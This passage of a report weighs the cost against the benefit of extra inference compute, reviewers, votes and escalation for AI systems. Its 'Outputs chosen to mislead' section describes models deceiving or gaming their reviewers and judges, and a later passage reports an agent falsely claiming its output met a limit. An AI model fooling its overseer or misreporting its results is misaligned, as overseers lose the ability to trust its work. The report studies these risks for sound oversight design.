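Direct measurements of how the catch rate changes with review compute are rare. In the clearest example, Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's code reviewer at different compute budgets on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code, and additional compute mostly reduced false alarms. But as the budget shrank, the catch rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, so cutting review compute is riskier there.

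This curve probably overstates how well small budgets perform. The test includes only problems that a similar reviewer had already found, so it leaves out any that both would miss. The researchers acknowledge that it also can't count new problems found with a larger budget.

How the reviewer can use its compute also matters. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole code base and could run programs than when it was shown only the lines that had changed.

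Researchers have also planted errors in scientific papers to measure how many AI reviewers find, but these studies compare different systems and don't test one system at different compute budgets. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 40.7% of 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers, 21 percentage points less than the best single model. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a system that keeps a running summary of the paper found 10 to 18 points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single pass did. The gain was only 1.5 points for errors in mathematical notation, which a reader can spot from the nearby text.

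*ProReviewer* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reviewer that investigates a paper before writing its report. It found 27% of the planted errors, while a system using a 397-billion-parameter model found 21%. The difference is about seven papers out of 115, which could be due to chance, but it suggests that how a reviewer works can matter as much as its size.

One of these comparisons, *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), holds compute fixed. It compares a reviewer that revises its initial concerns with one that uses the same number of calls and output tokens to write more criticism. The reviewer that wrote more criticism had more than twice the other's rate of serious overcriticism. Using extra compute to add criticism can therefore raise the false alarm rate, when using it to revise the initial concerns could have lowered it.

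When a monitor reads a model's reasoning, the monitor's reliability can also depend on how much compute that model uses. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ways of shortening or extending the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The results suggest that a model forced to reason briefly may leave out the factors behind its decisions. Shortening the reasoning to save tokens may therefore lower the monitor's catch rate.

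### Debate and self-critique on unsafe answers

Debate might also remove unsafe answers before an overseer sees them. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) gave small open models prompts that ask for harmful content and used LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to label the answers. In self-critique, each model criticised and revised its own answer according to written rules. In debate, three models argued for three rounds while GPT-4o-mini asked them probing questions. Self-critique produced 1,351 tokens per turn and debate 2,104, so the researchers gave self-critique more rounds until the totals nearly matched. Debate still ended with fewer unsafe answers, and further self-critique sometimes made a model less safe.

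It isn't clear that the exchange of arguments caused this, because some of the debaters also had a text memory of lessons from earlier unsafe answers. The next table shows the share of unsafe answers for two groups of three models, with and without that memory, at the standard number of rounds. HarmBench consists of direct harmful requests, and CoSafe consists of conversations that lead up to a harmful request.

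| Scheme | HarmBench, group 1 | HarmBench, group 2 | CoSafe, group 1 | CoSafe, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Debate without memory | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Debate with memory | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

On HarmBench, debate without memory did worse than self-critique, by a wide margin for the second group. On CoSafe, debate did better than self-critique even without memory. The token comparison counts only output tokens, which favours debate. A buyer could reasonably try adding memory or a set of rules first, since either may be cheaper than debate.

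### Reviews that miss the same faults

Repeating a review is the simplest way to use more compute for oversight. The invented figures below assume 1,000 outputs, 50 of them bad, and a person who examines anything that at least one review flags. Each review catches 70% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 4% of the good ones. One column assumes that each miss is independent of the others. The next assumes that the reviewer always misses ten of the 50 bad outputs and catches each of the others 87.5% of the time.

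| Reviews per output | Caught, independent misses | Caught, ten invisible faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| 3 | 49 | 40 | 110 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 318 |

A single round of review can't distinguish the two cases, because both start at 35. Suppose a review costs 6 cents and each false alarm costs $10 of a person's time. With ten invisible faults, going from one review to three costs about $170 per additional bad output caught, mostly because of false alarms. Going from three to ten costs another $2,500 and catches almost no more bad outputs. Requiring several reviews to agree would reduce the false alarms, but it would also let more bad outputs through.

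As with voting, using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Nine judge models then marked other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects real accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate.

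Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, a strong reviewer will share more blind spots with the strong model it reviews. A weaker reviewer from another family may have different blind spots, but it will miss more faults overall.

Carro and colleagues gave panels of model judges conflicting beliefs about each topic, then let them read a debate. Going from three to seven judges did not significantly improve accuracy under any procedure. Discussion among the judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges were drawn from five different models, but changed it from 50.9% to 48.1% when all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Money for a larger panel is probably better spent on different models than on more copies of the same one.

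### Outputs chosen to mislead

All these catch rates come from a particular mix of faults, and a model that wants to deceive its overseer would choose a different mix. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of faulty changes in a test. If its misses are independent, an author that can draft 20 faulty versions and recognise one that will pass has a 64% chance of getting one through, which lowers the catch rate to 36%. A perfect record on a benchmark doesn't remove this problem, because the 3/n bound covers only outputs like those in the test.

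An author built on the same model as the reviewer can presumably predict its verdict most easily. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer share a model, and Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean, direct way to measure whether it learns to avoid its own checks. They instead compare how often developers changed code in response to the reviewer's comments, which was after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by the model and 53% of comments on changes written by people. The gap may mean that the reviewer has become less useful on the model's own code, but neither figure includes faults that the reviewer never mentions.

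Training can also teach a model which arguments persuade a judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The evidence on faults that a model plants deliberately is somewhat more reassuring. In Backdoor Code, among the hidden malfunctions that worked, those written by more capable models were no harder to detect. But Engels and colleagues caution that many of the malfunctions would have been obvious to a person, and that they had instructed the models to deceive instead of training them to do it well. A buyer who needs to know how often a reviewer catches deliberate faults would have to let a strong model practise against that reviewer, and repeat the test at each review budget under consideration.

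## Deciding whether the next unit is worth paying for

The marginal cost per failure avoided is a price, and a buyer can't judge it without knowing what a failure costs. The next step is worth buying if:

fall in the chance of failure × loss from a failure > full cost of the step

The full cost includes any checks and, if someone has to wait for the answer, the waiting time.

In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, taking ten votes instead of one cut the failure rate by 4.4 percentage points. If each of the nine extra samples costs one cent, preventing one failure costs an average of $0.09 ÷ 0.044, or about $2.05. The extra samples are therefore worth buying if a failure costs more than that. They would be worth it for an office where a wrong answer takes ten minutes to correct, but not for a website where a wrong answer loses a 50-cent sale.

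If a failure costs $10,000, the same nine samples are worth $440, and one more sample would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of failure by one in a million. But accuracy in those tests levelled off at about ten votes, so the high stakes don't justify buying a thousand. The model still failed on 31.3% of questions, an expected loss of $3,130 per question. An hour of an expert's time at $100 would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of failure by one percentage point, so at these stakes further money is better spent on something other than votes.

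### When one wrong step spoils the task

Suppose a task has 100 steps that fail independently, and any failed step ruins the task. Taking nine extra samples at every step costs $9. The table shows three starting error rates per step, on the assumption that the extra samples cut each rate by 4.4 percentage points.

| Errors per step | Chance that the whole task succeeds | Loss per failed task above which $9 is worth paying |
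|---|---|---|
| 10% → 5.6% | 0.003% → 0.3% | $2,900 |
| 5% → 0.6% | 0.6% → 54.8% | $16.60 |
| 4.5% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 90.5% | $10.10 |

How much the samples are worth depends mostly on the errors that remain. In the top row, the task almost always fails with or without the samples, so they are worth paying for only when a great deal is at stake.

Judging the steps one at a time would give the wrong answer. If every step has a 5% error rate, improving just one raises the chance of finishing by less than 0.03 percentage points, because at least one of the other 99 will probably fail anyway. Improving that one step costs 9 cents, which is worth paying only if a failed task costs more than $328. Improving all 100 steps together is worth paying for once a failed task costs more than $16.60. Someone who loses $50 on a failed task would therefore benefit from improving all the steps, but would buy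 nothing if they judged each step separately.

### The value of a computation

The rule is a simple case of an older theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to carry out. Russell and Wefald developed the theory in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all that computing. The agent should stop and act when no computation has a positive value. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes using a similar measure, the expected value of computation, in a high-stakes medical domain.

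By this definition, a computation has value only if it could change the decision. If nine votes agree, a tenth is worth nothing, however high the stakes, because it can't change the result.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that, on average, the best policy performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and a failure costs $2, knowing the truth would be worth at most 20 cents, so the best policy uses at most 20 one-cent samples on average. It may use more on a particular question if the evidence keeps returning to an even balance between answers.

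Hay and colleagues show that policies that consider only the next computation tend to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one. Suppose two-option questions are answered by majority vote, and each run is right 70% of the time. A second vote either agrees with the first or ties with it, and breaking ties at random leaves the success rate at 70%. A third vote raises it to 78.4%, but someone who considers only the next vote would stop at one. However, whenever the next computation is worth its price on its own, the best policy also continues. That is therefore a good reason to buy the next unit, but if the unit isn't worth its price on its own, that isn't enough reason to stop until the buyer has also checked whether the next two, four or eight units are worth buying together.

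The same theory limits how many trials are worth running before choosing a scheme. Suppose the current scheme succeeds at a known rate λ, and a new scheme's rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. If each trial costs a fraction c of what is at stake, the best plan runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 trials. If the current scheme succeeds 90% of the time, $1,000 is at stake over all future tasks, and each trial costs $1, the limit is 87 trials. Detecting a small difference reliably takes far more, so for small jobs a buyer should often choose before the evidence is statistically significant.

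### Stopping when the best answer is good enough

When answers vary in quality instead of being right or wrong, a user can draw several and keep the best. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats the decision of when to stop as the Pandora's box problem, in which each box costs money to open and holds an unknown prize. The economist Martin Weitzman found the best policy in the 1970s. The user calculates a threshold τ at which the average amount by which the next answer would exceed τ, counting zero if it falls short, equals the cost of drawing it. The user then stops at the first answer that reaches τ.

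Suppose an answer is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $1. The expected excess over τ is then (1 − τ)²/2, and τ is the value at which this equals the price of a draw. If a draw costs 2 cents, τ is 80 cents, and reaching it takes five draws on average. If a draw costs half a cent, τ is 90 cents, and reaching it takes ten. The threshold stays the same however many draws have already failed.

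In practice the user doesn't know how good the answers to a new prompt tend to be, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate τ from the answers drawn so far, deliberately overestimating it while there are few. On two sets of prompts for chat models, their method matched the average score of best-of-N with 15 to 35% fewer answers. The score came from a reward model, so the method saves compute but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

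*Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) points out that the gain from another draw also depends on the spread of possible scores. If every answer to a prompt is worth 50 cents, a second one adds nothing. If half are worth nothing and half are worth $1, the average is still 50 cents, but the better of two is worth 75 cents on average. The paper trains a model to predict the spread of scores and the remaining length as it generates an answer. *Re-FORC* (2025) forecasts the gain from further reasoning and uses it to decide whether to stop, switch to another model or start again. *FrankenReport* (2026) applies the idea to long documents, estimating how much each section's quality would improve if it went from a sketch to a checked or expanded version.

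### Other uses of the money

A step can pass the rule and still be a bad purchase if spending the same money on something else would do more. The invented figures below are for 1,000 questions, where a single cheap run per question fails on 100 of them. Reviewing an answer takes $3 of a person's time. The last three columns show the net benefit, the loss avoided minus the extra cost.

| Option | Extra cost | Failures avoided | If a failure costs $5 | $100 | $1,000 |
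|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine more votes | $90 | 44 | $130 | $4,310 | $43,910 |
| One run of a stronger model | $150 | 60 | $150 | $5,850 | $59,850 |
| Nine more votes, with 100 split votes going to a person | $390 | 75 | −$15 | $7,110 | $74,610 |
| A person reviews every answer | $3,000 | 85 | −$2,575 | $5,500 | $82,000 |

Adding nine more votes passes the rule in every column but is never the best choice. The comparison should also include a better verifier, with the cost of building it spread over the tasks it will check.

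*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* makes such comparisons with a single formula, which adds the bill, the price of waiting, the price of an error times its probability, and the price of an unanswered question times its probability. It also estimates the price of an error in medical diagnosis. A malpractice suit costs about $500,000, doctors face about one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, two thirds of suits follow a real error, and about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. One error in 1,500 therefore leads to a suit, so an error costs the clinic $333 on average. This figure leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, which a hospital should include and a public regulator certainly would.

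The paper then compares three reasoning models with three others on hard mathematics problems. Ignoring waiting time, the reasoning models were the better value once an error cost more than one cent, according to the paper's summary, or 20 cents, according to its results. Both are far less than the cost of having a person redo the work. Once an error cost more than about 10 cents, sending every question to the best model generally beat a cascade that tried a cheaper one first. The paper concludes that people automating meaningful work should usually use the strongest model available. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but the argument depends mainly on inference being cheap compared with wages. It is a good reason to check what a stronger model would cost before paying for more votes from a weak one.

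The exception was one cascade that remained the better choice even when an error cost $10,000. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was worse on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was better at detecting its own mistakes. This matters because a cascade does better than passing questions to the next model at random to the extent that it passes on the ones its first model gets wrong.

A model should decline to answer when the chance of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of declining. If a failure costs $100 and a person can settle the question for $3, the model should hand over any question on which its answer is more than 3% likely to be wrong. Being able to hand over questions also limits the value of further compute. If the person is reliable, even compute that made the model's answer certain to be right would save at most $3 on that question, whether a failure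 costs $100 or $10,000.

A system can also stop an attempt partway through. The method in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) ends a line of reasoning when its estimated value falls below a threshold. A higher threshold saves more compute but cuts off more attempts that would have succeeded.

### Ending a vote early

The schemes so far allocate compute the same way on every task. Adjusting compute to each task can do better, and the easiest way to start is to stop a vote early, as the lead-by-k rule does. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) describes a related rule that stops the vote once the leading answer has reached a chosen probability of being the one the model gives most often.

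The decision rule can set how many votes ahead an answer must be before sampling stops. Suppose each run costs one cent and is right 90% of the time on two-option questions. The formulas for stopping at a lead of k votes then give these prices.

| Change in the required lead | Extra runs on average | Marginal cost per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 1.3 | $1.20 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.3 | $10 |
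| 4 to 5 | 1.25 | $92 |
| 6 to 7 | 1.25 | $7,500 |
| 7 to 8 | 1.25 | $67,000 |

A lead of three is appropriate when a failure costs $2, and a lead of seven when it costs $10,000. If the model is usually right on every question, a loss 5,000 times as large justifies only a little over twice as many runs.

Early stopping can save much of the compute spent on sampling. *Knowing When to Quit* cites a method that cut samples by over 30% on mathematics benchmarks. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) weights each vote by the model's confidence and reports costs about 70% lower than a standard vote on GSM8K with Gemma-3-4B. The saving is smaller when compared with a rule that already stops early. With Gemma-3-27B, using confidence instead of simple counts saved 41% of the compute, while accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.5%. *Make Every Penny Count*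 (2024) notes that early-stopping methods of the time still drew three or four samples on the easiest questions and paid for the input again each time they requested more.

None of these rules detects an error that the model repeats.

### Giving hard questions more samples

A buyer with a fixed budget should use the next sample on the question where it prevents the most failures. Feng and colleagues follow this principle in Blend-ASC, a method that sets the number of samples for each question during the vote. It gives difficult questions more samples, works with any total budget and needs no tuning.

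Difficulty alone isn't a good reason to spend more, though. The next table gives the marginal cost per failure avoided for three kinds of two-option question at 6 cents a run.

| Chance that one run is right | From one vote to three | From three votes to five |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $2.81 | $19.70 |
| 70% | $1.43 | $2.27 |
| 30% | More failures | More failures |

Someone who loses $3 on a failure should take three votes on questions of the first kind, five on those the model gets right 70% of the time, and only one on those it gets right 30% of the time. But you can't tell from the votes which questions are which, because they tend to split seven to three whether the model is right 70% of the time or 30%.

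Experiments have run into the same obstacle. In the three-vote test by Hu and colleagues, most of the useful debates were on questions where votes agreed. The researchers also trained statistical models to choose between voting and debate, using the vote split and the lengths of the question and its context. None did better than debating whenever all three votes differed. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to challenge its own unanimous answers, it changed all 127 of them, right and wrong alike, so its responses couldn't show where more compute was needed. The prompt may have caused this by asking for a reason the answer might be wrong.

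### Escalating after a failed check

An external check helps decide whether to pay for a retry, because a failed test shows that the first attempt was wrong. Sun and colleagues tested a policy that starts at the lowest reasoning effort and retries once at the highest only if the first attempt fails a check. The policy matched or beat always using the highest effort for all eight models on all four benchmarks. Median cost savings were 25.3% on the AIME, 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro.

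On Terminal-Bench, every model solved more tasks, but four cost more to run than before. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%, and Kimi K3 rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 30.5%. Costs rose by 88.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 38.8% for GLM-5.2. The policy saves money only if the expensive runs it avoids would have cost more than the cheap attempts that fail. If a low-effort run costs 20 cents and solves half the tasks, and those tasks would have cost 60 cents each at high effort, the policy avoids an average of 30 cents per task in high-effort runs and spends 20 cents on low-effort ones, for a net saving of 10 cents per task.

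Part of the gain in success comes from how the policies were compared. The researchers reconstructed the policy from recorded runs and assumed a reliable verdict on the first attempt, so it is credited with every task that either effort level solved, while the fixed policy gets only one try. They also used the recorded DeepSWE runs to make a fairer comparison, in which every policy gets a second try. The last column below applies the decision rule to their figures.

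| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest | Escalating is the best of the three if a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 | $0.51 to $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 | $3.60 to $9.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 | $12 to $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 | $47 to $127 |

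If a failure costs $100, the price of an hour of a programmer's time, the buyer should escalate with Sonnet 5 but start at the highest effort with the three GPT-5.6 models.

An escalation rule depends on how well its trigger identifies the tasks that need more effort. Weinberger and Hozez simulated a rule on their 25 hard coding tasks that escalated when a run showed signs of difficulty. It escalated 64 to 68% of the tasks and didn't improve the frontier. With Sonnet 5 it did about as well as always using extra-high effort, and with Opus 5 it did worse than always using low effort. Opus 5 had failed only eight of the 25 tasks at low effort, so at least half of its escalations were on tasks it had already solved. Opus 5 also solved one task fewer at extra-high effort than at low effort, so even a perfect trigger would have gained little.

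In a separate experiment on eight easier tasks, escalation rarely occurred because the tests visible to the agent usually passed. Those tests missed some errors. On a task with an ambiguous specification, Sonnet 5, when instructed to be efficient, passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones in three of five runs. The agent had not read the file that contained the requirements.

The model's own checks are not a substitute for an external test. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol, running at its highest effort, reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the external test showed that it did not. In Sun and colleagues' study, letting models choose an effort level from the task description gave no consistent advantage over assigning one at random.

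A buyer without a good check can still look at the default reasoning setting. Weinberger and Hozez applied the same adaptive effort control to Sonnet 5 in two agent programs. The control cut the bill by about 19% in Claude Code and 75% in DeepSeek Harness, which requested heavy reasoning on every call by default. The DeepSeek Harness runs solved every task with or without the control, so most of the original spending there was unnecessary.

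### Severe and rare failures

The rule depends on the loss from a failure and the reduction in its probability, both of which are uncertain for a rare disaster. Suppose a check halves the chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 20,000. If the disaster costs $1 million, the check is worth $50 per task. If it costs $100 million, the check is worth $5,000. People who disagree about the value of a life, or about who should bear the harm, can easily give estimates of the loss that far apart. Detecting the improvement would take about 470,000 trials with the check and as many without it, by the formula used earlier for comparing failure rates.

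Correlated errors can matter more than either number. Suppose one output in 10,000 would cause a $10 million loss if nobody stopped it, and each check misses 10% of such outputs. The table gives the expected loss per output under different assumptions about how often the checks miss the same outputs.

| How the checks fail | After two checks | After three checks | Value of the third check |
|---|---|---|---|
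| Independently | $10.00 | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| 5% of bad outputs are invisible to every check | $52.63 | $50.14 | $2.49 |
| All miss the same outputs | $100.00 | $100.00 | $0 |

In the middle row, a different kind of check that caught half of the invisible outputs would be worth about $25, ten times as much as another check of the same kind. A test with a few hundred planted faults can show whether two checks miss the same faults. That is more useful to know than the disaster rate, which a test of that size can't measure.

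It may also be cheaper to reduce the loss from a failure than the chance of one. If an agent works on a copy of a database, with a tested backup, a deletion that would have cost a million dollars can cause only an hour's delay.

If the loss is uncertain but not extreme, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* recommends finding the best option for a range of values, since the same option is often best over a wide range. It also suggests averaging over the possible losses, but for disasters this average can depend almost entirely on the worst case. A 90% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $1 billion average to about $101 million. Someone who puts the chance of the larger loss at 1% instead would get about $11 million.

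### Expected loss, fixed limits and gross disproportion

The rule used so far minimises expected loss. Organisations that face severe failures often use other rules. One is a fixed limit that a system must meet before use, such as no more than two disasters per million outputs. Another comes from British safety law. A 1949 court case over a miner's death established that an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Engineers call this rule ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

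The rules can lead to different decisions about the same purchase. In the middle row of the last table, suppose the third check costs $20 per output. Its benefit is only $2.49, so the expected-loss rule rejects it. ALARP requires it if "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, because $20 is less than $24.90. A limit of two disasters per million is stricter still. The third check only lowers the rate from 5.3 per million to 5.0, so nobody may run the system under that limit until someone finds a different kind of check.

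The case for minimising expected loss is that it prevents the most harm for the money. A fixed limit can force a company to spend heavily on the last step towards compliance while ignoring a larger risk elsewhere. The weakness of minimising expected loss is that the result depends on a disputed estimate of the loss, usually made by the party that pays for the checks, while other people may suffer the harm.

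A fixed limit protects those people without requiring agreement on what their losses are worth, and outsiders can tell whether a developer has met it. But it gives no reason to improve a system that already passes, even if the improvement costs almost nothing. Compliance can also be very hard to show, since demonstrating a failure rate below two per million takes about 1.5 million trials without a failure. And a limit may still put a price on failures. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* assumes conditions under which the cheapest system within a given error limit is also the best system at some price per error, and proves that varying the prices then traces out the whole frontier. Where those conditions hold, whoever sets the limit has in effect chosen a price, and should work out what it is.

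ALARP puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop spending, which makes sense when the estimates of loss and benefit could both be much too low. Its main weakness is that "grossly" has no exact meaning. It also doesn't prevent spending on worthless checks. Weighting a check's benefit tenfold makes no difference if the benefit is zero, and a developer who assumes that errors are independent could spend heavily on checks that all miss the same faults.

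Expected loss is the right rule for ordinary failures that the buyer pays for. For severe failures that fall on others, the system should run only if its risk is within a set limit, and the risk should then be reduced as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Weinberger and Hozez propose a similar combination for everyday work, a controller that minimises cost while keeping the chance of success close to that of the normal setting. They have not tested it, but the condition would stop a controller from saving money by giving up on hard tasks.

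### The procedure and the signs to stop

1. Decide what counts as a failure and who bears the loss. Write down a low and a high estimate, and treat severe failures separately.
2. List the options, including a stronger model, a higher effort setting, more samples, a better check, human review and declining to answer.
3. Run them on the same tasks, which should resemble the real work. Record failures, refusals and the full cost, including checks and waiting.
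4. Put the options in order of cost, remove the dominated ones, and calculate the marginal cost per failure avoided for each step.
5. Move up until the next step costs more per failure avoided than a failure does. Do this for both estimates of the loss.
6. If the two estimates lead to different choices, or the gain is within the noise, test further only if the stakes justify the cost of the trials.
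7. Within the chosen option, spend by case. Start cheaply and escalate after a failed external check, end votes early, and hand over questions that a person can settle for less.
8. For severe failures, set a limit that the system must meet, look for checks with different blind spots, and keep adding protection until the cost is grossly disproportionate.
9. Repeat the measurements when the model, the prices or the mix of tasks changes.

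Several signs suggest that spending on a task or a scheme should stop.

- No result of the next few computations could change the answer or the action.
- Extra runs keep agreeing on answers that turn out to be wrong. A different model or check may still help.
- Further attempts produce more wrong answers that pass the check than right ones.
- An agent keeps repeating work it has finished. In Weinberger and Hozez' coding runs, those with the most redundant checking cost 18 times as much as those with none, with no higher success rate.
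- A person could settle the question for less than the next step costs.
- The gain disappears on new tasks, or when the baseline gets the same budget.
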